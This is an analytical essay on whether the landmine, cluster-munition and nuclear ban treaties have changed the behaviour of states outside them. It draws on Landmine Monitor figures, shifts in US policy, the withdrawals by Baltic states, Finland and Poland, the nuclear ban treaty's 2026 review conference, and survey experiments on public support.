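Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* makes the best-known argument that the mine ban changed states outside it. He chose landmines as a hard case because governments usually guard decisions about national security closely, and the strongest military powers opposed the treaty or stayed away from it. He concludes that the treaty created a new social standard that changed the behaviour of both members and outsiders, including the United States.

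The records on exports, production and use support him to different degrees. The figures come mostly from Landmine Monitor, an annual survey that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published since 1999. The campaign wants the ban to succeed, but no other source covers the subject as fully.

Exports changed most. At least nine non-members, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, declared moratoriums on selling mines abroad, although some covered only certain types. By the late 1990s the open trade in anti-personnel mines had almost ended.

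Landmine production also fell. More than fifty countries had once made landmines, and about forty stopped. Most of these joined the treaty, but Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped without joining. India, Pakistan, China, Russia, Myanmar and others continued to make mines or kept the right to do so.

The use of mines changed least where governments saw a need for them. Russia laid mines in Chechnya after the treaty came into force. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002, and Myanmar's army has never stopped laying mines. Still, the number of governments laying mines fell for two decades. Landmine Monitor 2018 could confirm new use by only one government, Myanmar's.

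These changes fit Bower's account, but some came too early to credit easily to the treaty. The American export moratorium began in 1992, five years before anyone signed, and several other changes date from the mid-1990s. The campaign against mines was already active then and may well have caused them. If so, public pressure changed these states' behavior, and the treaty partly recorded a change already under way.

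Another explanation is falling demand. After the Cold War, many armies prepared less for a large land invasion, where minefields are most useful. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare members and non-members that faced similar threats, and account for the fact that states with little use for mines were the most likely to join. Few statistical studies do this. Bower relies on case histories, which can show that officials took the norm into account but can't easily show what they would have done without it.

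Bower's second case is the International Criminal Court, which 120 states voted to create in 1998 over the opposition of the United States, China and Israel. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use force to free any American the court detained. Yet in 2005 the United States let the UN Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 it joined Russia and China in voting to refer Libya. All three were willing to use the court against other governments, but the United States imposed sanctions on court officials when the court's prosecutors turned to Israeli leaders, and Russia put judges on a wanted list after the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. The comparison with mines is imperfect because the court can prosecute citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory, while the mine ban has no such legal power over outsiders.

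### The United States and landmines

American policy is the best test of how much a norm can influence a state outside a ban, because the United States can make and lay mines without anyone's permission and its presidents have had to explain their choices in public.

American forces last used mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War. Congress stopped mine exports the following year, and in 1994 President Clinton told the UN that the world should eventually eliminate the weapon. In 1996 he gave up mines that stay live indefinitely, except in Korea, but kept those that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. He refused to sign the treaty in 1997, but ordered the military to look for alternatives to mines. In 1998 his government said that the United States would join by 2006 if it found them, which gave the treaty's supporters good reason to expect American membership.

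In 2004, George W. Bush abandoned the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty. He kept self-destructing mines indefinitely, but promised that American forces would stop using long-lived mines after 2010, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't ban.

In 2014 Barack Obama returned to a position close to the treaty's. The United States would not produce or buy any more anti-personnel mines and would use them only to defend South Korea. Donald Trump cancelled these limits in January 2020 and let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere. Joe Biden restored the limits in June 2022.

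In November 2024, Biden's government decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the mine ban treaty, breaking with a 32-year-old export policy. Mine survivors joined a protest against the decision later that month at the treaty's five-yearly review conference in Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). In December 2025, the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered an end to Biden's landmine policy, including its geographical limits on use. Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition lists the United States as a "possible" user of mines in the preceding year, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

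American landmine policy has reversed five times since 2004, each time after the presidency changed party. Most of the limits on mines were executive decisions, so a later administration could cancel them without asking Congress. The treaty still influenced the content of these policies. Obama and Biden described their policies as steps towards its standard, and even Bush and the first Trump administration defended self-destructing mines as safer for civilians, appealing to the treaty's own aim of protecting them.

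Between 1991 and 2024, the United States fought long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but its only confirmed use of anti-personnel mines was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. American forces had overwhelming air power and faced insurgents rather than advancing armies, so they gave up little by not using mines, though supporters of the ban can still count this as restraint. In Korea, where American planners did expect an invading army, every administration kept the option of using mines. President Biden, who had restored the limits on mines, approved sending them to Ukraine when it was trying to stop Russian infantry.

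### The figures in late 2026

The figures below come from the 2026 editions of Landmine Monitor and Cluster Munition Monitor, as reported in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster Munitions* (2026) and a Mines Action Canada release (2026). The mine casualties include people hurt by other explosives left behind after fighting.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
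| Membership | 162 states | 112 states, plus 12 signatories |
| Governments with confirmed recent use | Ukraine (a member); Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine (none a member) |
| States that produce them or keep the option | 15, of which India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear active | 18, with evidence of new production in nine |
| Stocks destroyed by members | More than 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, containing 179 million submunitions |
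| People killed or injured in 2025 | At least 6,929 | At least 1,063 |

The bans have worked most clearly among their members. Of the 162 states in the mine ban, 157 report having no stockpile, including 94 that had one and finished destroying it. The Monitor has found no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state since it joined the convention banning them. Part of this record is explained by the fact that states that expected to need the weapon mostly stayed out. But 42 members of the cluster convention had stocks and destroyed them, so joining had a practical effect in those countries.

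Mine casualties are a poor measure of the treaty's effect on states outside it. Estimates from the 1990s, none of them based on a systematic count, exceeded 20,000 a year. Landmine Monitor's total fell to about 3,500 in 2013, rose to 7,093 in 2020, fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and has risen every year since, according to figures in the Russian outlet The Insider. Much of this change has little to do with what governments decide about mines. Casualties in Syria rose by over 50% in 2025 because refugees returned to contaminated land, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines improvised by armed groups caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type.

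Factory-made mines are more relevant because armies lay most of them. They killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011, according to *2025 landmine monitor out now* by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity.

Cluster munition casualties follow government decisions more closely. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 casualties in 2025, and leftover submunitions caused the other 117. Of the total, 927 were in Ukraine. The total was the third-highest since the count began in 2010, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. The highest was 1,172 in 2022, the year Russia began its full-scale invasion.

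The trade in cluster munitions has also revived among states outside the ban. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. In 2026 the United States and Turkey both disclosed plans for more. Russia has fired North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, which looked like the kind of change Bower describes in such states. But in September 2025 Israel signed a contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

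*Klasebomber drepte og såret over 900 mennesker i Ukraina i fjor*, an article in the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that the convention's supporters hoped to make the weapon so disreputable that non-signers would stop using it too, but that events now seem to be moving the other way. Russia's position is especially discouraging for them. It has long maintained that cluster munitions are lawful and that any harm comes from using them improperly, so it doesn't accept the standard by which others condemn it.

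### The states that left

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to withdraw from the cluster convention, and its government argued that it couldn't renounce a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine and might use against Lithuania. The withdrawal took effect in March 2025, and 47 countries formally condemned it, according to JURIST.

That same month the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland followed in April. All five cited the worsening security situation near Russia. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the three Baltic states left at the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

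Some of the five plan to acquire large numbers of mines. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, about five times the reported US stock, and its officials have talked of laying them along the borders and exporting them to allies. Finland, which joined the treaty only in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, plans to start making a million new ones in 2028. Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire mines.

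Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the treaty, a withdrawal by a state at war doesn't take effect until the war ends. Negotiators included this clause because armies are most tempted to lay mines during a war. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts responded that the treaty doesn't allow suspension. The treaty's members also concluded at their December 2025 meeting that Ukraine remains bound by it.

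Ukraine has nevertheless produced and used mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones. It also failed to destroy more than 3.3 million old mines by its 2010 deadline, according to TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments*. TASS is a Russian state agency with reason to emphasize Ukraine's violations, but it is quoting Landmine Monitor, and Human Rights Watch describes the same conduct.

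Russia never joined the mine ban. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports the Monitor's finding that mines and other explosive remnants in Ukraine represent the most extensive use of mines in decades. Whatever pressure the treaty put on non-members did not prevent this, and the war in Ukraine drove five members to leave the treaty.

The treaty has not collapsed, however. It had 166 members in December 2025, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Five have since left, the only members to do so, and Lebanon has joined in the middle of a conflict. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined earlier in 2025.

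### Did the norm hold only while it was cheap?

One reading of this history is that states gave up mines when they seemed unnecessary and took them back when they seemed useful. The five withdrawals fit this reading well. All five countries are close to Russia, and all acted after seeing minefields slow attacking armies in Ukraine. None faced much resistance at home, and Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. American policy also fits, given the exception for Korea and the shipments to Ukraine.

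On the other reading, the norm held for most members and still makes it politically harder to go back to these weapons. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, although its border is short and lies in the far north. Ukraine is fighting for survival and already lays antipersonnel mines, yet it long stated that it "does not produce" them, according to the Monitor as quoted by TASS. Such a denial helps a government only if the truth would embarrass it with countries whose support it needs.

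The practical obstacles to taking up mines again are easier to demonstrate than the damage to a government's reputation. Finland must wait until 2028 for mines it once had in storage, because it destroyed them and has to set up production again. A government that leaves the treaty must also give six months' notice and can't leave in the middle of a war, so it has to decide before the war starts. These obstacles would affect even a government that cared nothing for its image. They don't restrain states that never joined, such as Russia, which had its mines ready in 2022.

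The first reading better explains the behaviour of threatened states and of outsiders. The second describes most of the remaining members, but many of these have no hostile army nearby, so their loyalty is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against landmines, suggests that the departing governments mainly want to show voters that they are doing something, and asks how mines could protect anyone from drones. If she is right, some of these governments may lose interest once they work out the cost. But Ukrainian forces now use drones to lay mines, so drones may be raising demand for mines as well as lowering it.

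### A minor weapon and a decisive one

Military opinion in the 1990s helped make the mine ban possible. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study, endorsed by serving and retired officers, which found that anti-personnel mines had rarely decided a battle. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the Gulf War, told Clinton in an open letter that the United States could do without the mines. Armies also had substitutes that the treaty permits, such as sensors and anti-vehicle mines.

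Nuclear-armed states regard their weapons as the final protection against defeat and know of no substitute. Five European democracies took back landmines, a weapon of modest value, three years after a neighbour was invaded. A country whose survival seems to depend on nuclear deterrence is much less likely to give it up for the sake of its reputation. Any attempt to repeat the landmine model, as campaigners now propose for autonomous weapons, faces a similar difficulty when the strongest armies consider the technology decisive.

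The comparison is less discouraging about use. A junior officer can order a minefield, and in a long war officers may give thousands of such orders with little thought, so a norm against mines has to influence many people. Normally only a head of government can order a nuclear attack, and that leader would have to consider retaliation and the reaction of allies as well as the norm. A ban that reinforces the existing habit of non-use requires less change from the possessors than the mine ban required from armies that were still laying mines.

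The mine ban's greatest achievement was that governments that joined it destroyed 55 million of their own mines. Members of the nuclear ban have no warheads to destroy, because every nuclear warhead belongs to a government that has not joined.

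## What has the nuclear ban treaty changed since 2021?

Members of the nuclear ban treaty have no warheads to destroy, so they have to show other kinds of results. In 2021 Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Beatrice Fihn of ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty, set out what those results should be. In the first few years, members would start to carry out their duties, and banks, cities and other bodies in countries outside the treaty would begin to follow its norm. Within a decade, outside governments, including some with nuclear weapons, would engage with the treaty and bring their weapons policies closer to it, and over time they would join.

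Williams uses this forecast to assess the treaty on three criteria: implementation, adherence to the norm, and membership. Although she is a critic of the treaty, she finds that its supporters have carried out their strategy with some success. They have shifted the conversation to the effects of nuclear weapons on people and written this view into law. But the strategy has not produced disarmament.

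The deadline has passed for only the first part of the forecast, since Sanders-Zakre and Fihn allowed ten years for changes in the nuclear-armed states' policies and Williams was writing after five. She concedes that the treaty is young but thinks it is fair to check progress early, because its supporters stressed speed so heavily when they negotiated it.

### What members have done with it

The members first met in Vienna in June 2022, when 66 states had ratified the treaty. They set up a scientific advisory group and a programme of work between meetings, and adopted a 50-point action plan, which Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022) describe in *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*.

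Article 4 of the treaty left the deadline for destroying nuclear weapons to the first meeting of the parties, which set one in Vienna. A nuclear-armed state that joins has ten years to eliminate its weapons, according to ICAN's *Vienna Declaration and Action Plan*, and the members can extend this by up to five years, according to CPNN's *Vienna*, a peace network's report of the meeting. A country that hosts another state's weapons has 90 days to have them removed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, confirms the 90-day limit and traces the decisions to an annex of the meeting's official report. Williams is therefore mistaken when she writes that the only timeline so far is that nuclear-armed states must give up their weapons "immediately". In the treaty, that word applies to taking weapons off operational status.

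A possessor could not realistically destroy thousands of warheads at once, but the United States and Russia have each dismantled thousands over ten or fifteen years. The real deadline is therefore much more feasible than the one Williams describes. The 90-day limit is more demanding because it would give a country such as Belgium or Germany three months to end a hosting arrangement that dates from the Cold War, although a government could agree on the removal with Washington before joining.

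Williams makes a stronger case about the members' routine work. They were supposed to agree on guidelines for reporting what they do for victims and contaminated land, and she says they were still struggling with this in 2025. Only half had submitted reports, though the study she cites for this dates from 2023. The scientific group had mostly restated the treaty's language on verification and outlined a flexible framework. Many members are small states with few diplomats and no nuclear specialists, which probably explains some of the delay. But reporting takes little effort, so a government that doesn't report is not giving the treaty much attention.

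### Kazakhstan's missile range

The most awkward question about compliance concerns Kazakhstan, one of the treaty's most committed members. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests there, and Kazakh diplomats cite that history when they argue for abolition. Kazakhstan presided over the third meeting of the parties in March 2025, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York* (2025). But it also lets Russia use the Sary-Shagan missile range on its territory, and in April 2023 Russia launched an intercontinental missile, of a kind built to carry nuclear warheads, from southern Russia to a target there.

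The ban treaty forbids members to assist anyone "in any way" with an activity it prohibits, such as developing nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan's government answered that it had kept its obligations, because the test involved no nuclear weapon or nuclear explosive device.

The wording gives Kazakhstan a reasonable defence. The treaty refers to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", defines neither, and does not mention missiles. The older Treaty of Tlatelolco defines a nuclear weapon and excludes any delivery vehicle that can be separated from the explosive. If the same definition applies to the ban treaty, a missile with a dummy warhead is not a nuclear weapon.

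Yet an intercontinental missile has hardly any use except to deliver a nuclear warhead, and Russia tests such missiles to keep its arsenal working. If members may host those tests, the ban on assistance covers little more than the warhead. Williams reports that the members have largely kept silent on this and similar cases. They may have good diplomatic reasons, since Kazakhstan shares a very long border with Russia and depends on it for trade and transport. Still, Kazakhstan allowed the tests in the clearest case so far where a member could have refused a possessor something it values.

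Williams raises a second compliance problem, about members that may have American nuclear protection. She describes Palau and the Philippines as states with a Compact of Free Association, an agreement that makes the United States responsible for a country's defence, but she is wrong about the Philippines, which is an ally under an ordinary 1951 defence treaty. The three states with such compacts are Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia. Only Palau has joined the ban, while Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists Micronesia as opposed and the Marshall Islands as undecided.

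Her question still applies to Palau and the Philippines. Both rely on the United States for defence, and neither has clearly said that it would refuse nuclear help in a war. The Philippines' position is easier to defend because its 1987 constitution commits it to a policy of freedom from nuclear weapons on its territory. Palau has handed over authority for its defence, so it is harder to see what it could refuse. If either country counts as protected by American nuclear weapons, Williams's later statement that no nuclear ally ever joined the treaty is also wrong, and the distinction between members and umbrella states is less clear than both sides usually suggest.

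### Membership has slowed

The treaty had 51 parties at the end of 2020, and the United Nations status record showed 73 in March 2025. The following counts come from that record, the ratification dates listed in Hiroshima for Peace's *Status of Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), and the total that WPXI reported in December 2026.

| Period | New parties | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
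| 2021 | 8 | 59 |
| 2022 | 9 | 68 |
| 2023 | 1 | 69 |
| 2024 | 4 | 73 |
| January 2025 to early December 2026 | 2 | 75 |

Seventeen states joined the treaty in the first two years after it entered into force, and seven have joined in the almost four years since. Some slowing is normal, because the keenest governments ratify first and the rest must find parliamentary time. Supporters also point to the number of states that have signed or joined, which passed half of the world's total after steps by Kyrgyzstan and Ghana, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). In Oceania, where three nuclear powers tested bombs, 12 of 16 states are parties. In Asia, 33 of 45 states are parties, signatories or other supporters, by the Ban Monitor's count.

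Most of these countries were never likely to acquire nuclear weapons, so the decisions of governments closer to the dispute are better evidence of the treaty's influence. Sweden and Switzerland had both backed the humanitarian campaign and voted to adopt the treaty in 2017. A Swedish government inquiry concluded in 2019 that Sweden should not join the treaty, because as written it would rule out future NATO membership and could harm existing cooperation with the alliance. ICAN said the inquiry had misunderstood the treaty. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the inquiry was right to treat membership as a real possibility.

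Switzerland is a bigger problem for the theory that domestic pressure will bring governments into the treaty. It belongs to no alliance, polls there favoured joining, and parliament instructed the government to join. The government has repeatedly refused, citing the worsening security situation and its preference for working through the NPT. If voters and legislators can't bring a neutral country into the treaty, they will find it even harder in a country that hosts American nuclear bombs.

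Australia has also disappointed supporters. In 2018 Anthony Albanese, then in opposition, persuaded the Labor Party to commit to signing and ratifying the treaty once in government. Since he became prime minister in 2022, Australia has sent observers to the treaty's meetings but has not signed it.

Governments can show sympathy for the treaty by observing its meetings without joining. Williams lists Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden as NATO members that observed the 2022 meeting, although Finland and Sweden had not yet joined NATO. The German delegate said at the meeting that Germany could not join the treaty because membership would conflict with NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence. Germany and Norway also observed the second meeting in 2023, but neither attended the third in 2025. Their interest had looked like the outside engagement that Sanders-Zakre and Fihn forecast,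 but it faded within three years.

### Warheads and investors

Williams suggests that if the norm against nuclear weapons were taking hold, states would rely on them less or have fewer. The total number has fallen since the treaty entered into force, from about 13,080 in January 2021 to 12,241 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm institute. The fall comes from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number in military stockpiles, available for use, was about 9,600 in both years. China's arsenal grew from about 350 to about 600 over the same period. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as Geo News reported.

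There is no evidence here that the ban has reduced any state's arsenal, and a reduction would have been surprising. Nuclear forces take decades to plan and build, and China began expanding its forces and the United States began modernising its own for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

Campaigners have had more success with investors, who are easier to persuade than defence ministries. By early 2022, campaigners had counted 101 financial institutions with policies that excluded companies involved in nuclear weapons. According to Williams, the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, dropped such companies in 2019, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. Sanders-Zakre and Fihn predicted that bodies inside non-member states would act this way.

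The sums still invested are far larger. ICAN counted $748 billion of investment in nuclear weapon producers between 2017 and 2019. Many of these companies also make airliners or satellites, so the figure overstates the money behind the weapons, and a fund that sells their shares has little effect on the weapons programme. The war in Ukraine has made arms companies more respectable to investors. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors, a large German fund manager, stopped excluding nuclear weapons made within the terms of the NPT from some of its sustainable funds. Its new rule follows the NPT's distinction between permitted and forbidden arsenals, which the ban treaty's supporters want to end.

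### How supporters answer

Supporters say that bad news about arsenals makes the ban more necessary. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who presided over the Vienna meeting, argued there that the treaty was the only nuclear trend moving in the right direction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. He also argues that countries other than the possessors and their allies have security at stake. A nuclear war would harm countries that had no part in it, so he thinks their fear of one deserves as much weight as an ally's fear of losing protection. Williams agrees on this point.

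Kjølv Egeland, a Norwegian scholar sympathetic to the treaty, argues that membership may be the wrong measure of its effect. Pressure on a nuclear-armed democracy might make its government more willing to negotiate seriously with other nuclear-armed states, even if it doesn't join. That is plausible, though no such negotiations are under way.

The supporters' best evidence is probably the G20 leaders' declaration in November 2022 that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". The G20 includes the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India, none of which accepts the ban. Five months earlier, the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats in Vienna, and campaigners claim that the G20 text drew on the members' language. Indonesia, which had signed the treaty, hosted the summit. But Russia's threats over Ukraine had alarmed governments of every kind that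 year, and they could have agreed on that sentence without the treaty. Russia has made further nuclear threats since endorsing the declaration.

### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they attack "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), and call on all other states to join the treaty. They also warn that using artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risk of war, and ask nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

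In May, by contrast, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet had presided over an NPT review that ended without an agreed text. In New York he represented Vietnam, a member of the ban treaty, and urged states to recruit new members through regional talks and nuclear-weapon-free zones, according to VietnamPlus. The ban's members had an easier task, however, because they already agreed about deterrence and every government that might have objected was absent.

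The most practical decision concerned people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. A UN-managed programme will match affected communities with offers of help from governments, private organisations and other donors. PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* (2026), from an Italian partner of the campaign, describes the programme as voluntary, so communities can present their needs but nobody has to meet them.

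Members put off creating an international trust fund, which would have given the programme its own money. Kazakhstan had raised the idea at the March 2025 meeting, and the parties promised to keep working on it. The difficulty is understandable, because members would be paying for damage done by countries outside the treaty, and many members are poor. Still, by their supporters' own timetable, they should be carrying out this kind of duty by now, and they have set up an exchange for offers before securing any lasting source of funds.

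### Did the treaty influence Britain and France?

At the end of the conference, Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, claimed the conference had already affected nuclear-armed states. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had widened its compensation law that same week. She said both governments knew the conference would deal with this subject.

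About 22,000 servicemen witnessed British tests in the 1950s and 1960s, and veterans campaigned from 1984 for an explanation of their illnesses before winning the inquiry, according to WPXI's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry*. In September 2026 a former defence minister, Tobias Ellwood, said he had inadvertently misled parliament in 2018 about whether the defence ministry held information on blood tests taken from the men. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met some of the veterans five years earlier. In the Prime Minister's Office's *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans* (2026), he credits the courage of the former servicemen and their families and says that the tests contributed to a nuclear deterrent "that we all rely upon today to keep us safe".

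The French law also began well before the conference. It came out of a parliamentary inquiry, and its sponsors introduced it on 2 December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Reconnaître les victimes de l'exposition aux essais nucléaires français* (2025). The Senate passed it in May 2026, and the National Assembly gave it final approval on 1 December by 203 votes to none, with 99 abstentions. Anyone who has a listed illness and lived in French Polynesia for at least six months between July 1966 and the end of 1974 no longer has to prove exposure to radiation.

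The French government does not appear to have been trying to impress the conference. It supported the bill at first but tried to narrow it in the last week, citing a cost of €2.3 billion, according to Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie*. Deputies rejected its amendment to limit the area covered in Polynesia.

So Parke's claim rests mainly on the coincidence of dates. A weaker version is more believable. The treaty's supporters have given test survivors a regular platform at the UN, which may have helped veterans and Polynesian politicians keep the subject under discussion at home. But neither decision changed the British or French arsenals. Britain is investigating its past tests and France is compensating victims of its own, but both are still modernising their weapons.

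### Does the pressure fall on the wrong governments?

Britain and France could respond to veterans and islanders because both have parliaments and a free press. Critics see this reliance on democratic institutions as the treaty's main weakness. ICAN's appeal to cities has supporters in Berlin, Rome, Washington and New York, and its pledge for legislators has gathered signatures in the United States, Britain and France. Williams notes that campaigners have put no comparable pressure on China or North Korea, where arsenals are growing fastest.

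She also objects that the members treat all the possessors alike. At the 2022 NPT review, a joint statement by the ban's supporters condemned nuclear threats without naming Russia, which had been making them for months. Williams thinks this puts Russia's threats and China's build-up on the same moral level as the American programme to replace old weapons while keeping their number steady. Like the Carnegie analysts, she fears that a ban that succeeded only in democracies would weaken their ability to deter Russia and China.

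Kmentt replies that open societies debate such questions first on every subject, which explains why campaigners work where they do. On even-handedness, he answers that the danger comes from the weapons themselves. It makes no difference to a country downwind of a nuclear war whose warheads caused it. There was also a practical reason not to single out Russia, because Kazakhstan would have found it hard to sign a statement that did.

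The members could still distinguish between nuclear-armed states without accepting any of their arsenals. Williams proposes that they work with those that value transparency and lower risks, and hold the others to account. Kmentt has resisted such cooperation because, he says, nuclear-armed states mainly want to reduce the risks that undermine deterrence. He has a point, but a hotline or a notice of missile launches lowers the chance of war whatever the motive.

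### What experiments show about voters

The strategy assumes that voters in democracies support the ban, keep supporting it when their government argues against it, and can change policy. Researchers have tested each assumption.

Polls usually find majorities in favour of the treaty. In 2017 ICAN reported a YouGov survey in which 75% of British people wanted their government to take part in the negotiations, although Williams could no longer find the original data. Few respondents have heard of the treaty before being asked, so their first reaction may not last once they hear the case against it.

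In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2022) tested how messages against the treaty affected the survey answers of 1,219 Americans. Some participants read US government criticisms of the treaty, others learned that people like themselves opposed it, and a comparison group saw neither. The researchers assigned participants to these groups at random, so differences between the groups' answers show the effect of the messages.

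Most Americans in the survey favoured disarmament at first, but criticism lowered their support. The government's arguments about security and existing institutions lowered it the most. Hearing that their peers disapproved also reduced it, which suggests that a government's message can influence people who never hear it directly.

These results are discouraging for campaigners, who cannot expect a government to stay silent if the treaty ever becomes a serious issue. But the experiment gave the government an advantage it would not have in a real debate, because participants read the criticism and answered at once, without hearing the other side. Researchers have often found that the effect of a single message shrinks when people hear a rival argument, or after a few days.

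Support is firmer in Japan, which has suffered nuclear attack and now relies on American nuclear protection. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) surveyed 1,333 people for *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* and found about 75% in favour of joining. None of the several arguments they tested against the treaty turned a majority against it. Yet Japan's government has not joined the treaty or even sent observers to its main meetings. Foreign policy rarely decides Japanese elections, and voters who favour the ban may still choose a party for its policies on taxes or pensions even if it opposes the ban.

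Poll results also depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In *When do the Dutch want to join the nuclear ban treaty?*, Michal Onderco and colleagues (2021) gave people in the Netherlands more choices than yes or no. Many wanted their country to join only if NATO allies or nuclear-armed states did so too. A yes-or-no poll would count them as supporters of the treaty, although their view is close to that of the Dutch government, which says it wants a world without nuclear weapons but will not act alone.

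Politicians do sometimes respond to public opinion. In *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?*, Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia (2022) showed some members of the British parliament polling about a British military presence in the South China Sea, and found that it influenced their preferences. Polling would probably influence British politicians less on the country's nuclear weapons. Few have careers that depend on their position on the South China Sea, but most have a settled position on nuclear weapons, and in 2016 the House of Commons voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry them.

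Public opinion can also favor nuclear weapons, as in South Korea, where polls find majority support for acquiring them. A campaign that relies on governments following their voters has no good way to respond when voters want these weapons.

None of this research shows how the ban might affect Russia, China or North Korea. Nobody can run an independent survey in North Korea. Pollsters can ask some questions in Russia and China, but respondents may hide their views and have heard little except the official case for the weapons. Even a reliable finding that most Russians disliked nuclear weapons would not show how public opinion could influence the Kremlin's decisions.

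Any pressure the ban puts on Moscow or Beijing is more likely to come through other governments. Both seek good relations with countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where the treaty has most of its members, and both accepted the G20's sentence on nuclear threats at a summit hosted by one of those countries. To find out whether this matters, researchers would need to study what diplomats from countries such as Indonesia, South Africa and Kazakhstan tell Russia and China in private, and what those countries would be willing to withhold. So far, Kazakhstan has continued to let Russia use a missile range on its territory.

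## What has the NPT achieved with possessors inside, and does the ban weaken it?

The NPT also began in 1970 without France and China, two possessors that joined only in 1992. France told the UN in 1968 that it would behave exactly as the treaty's members did, and it came to follow most of the rules. In 1978 it backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. China denounced the treaty as a superpower plot. In the early 1980s, by most accounts, it helped Pakistan become a possessor by giving it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons.

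But the United States and the Soviet Union were in the NPT from the start, and many of the countries able to build a bomb in 1970 were allied with one or the other. If the two superpowers' membership mattered, its effects should be visible in how many states later acquired the bomb and in what happened to the existing arsenals.

### Fewer possessors than Kennedy feared

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, dozens of other countries have the money and skill to build them.

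Kennedy's warning is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, because he was arguing for action and most analysts of the time assumed that a country would build the bomb once it could. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) lists thirteen members that took steps towards nuclear weapons and then stopped, for different reasons. Argentina had already ended its nuclear rivalry with Brazil when it joined the NPT in 1995. It had mocked the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Iraq was a member throughout its secret programme, which it kept going until it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

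Pessimists about the NPT, such as the political scientist Richard Betts, conclude that the treaty reflects restraint rather than causing it. On their view, states that don't want the bomb sign the treaty, and a state that needs the bomb to survive will ignore it. Optimists answer that inspections make cheating riskier and reassure neighbours. They add that membership gives some domestic groups a reason to favour compliance, since the operators of nuclear power stations depend on foreign supplies that a weapons programme would put at risk.

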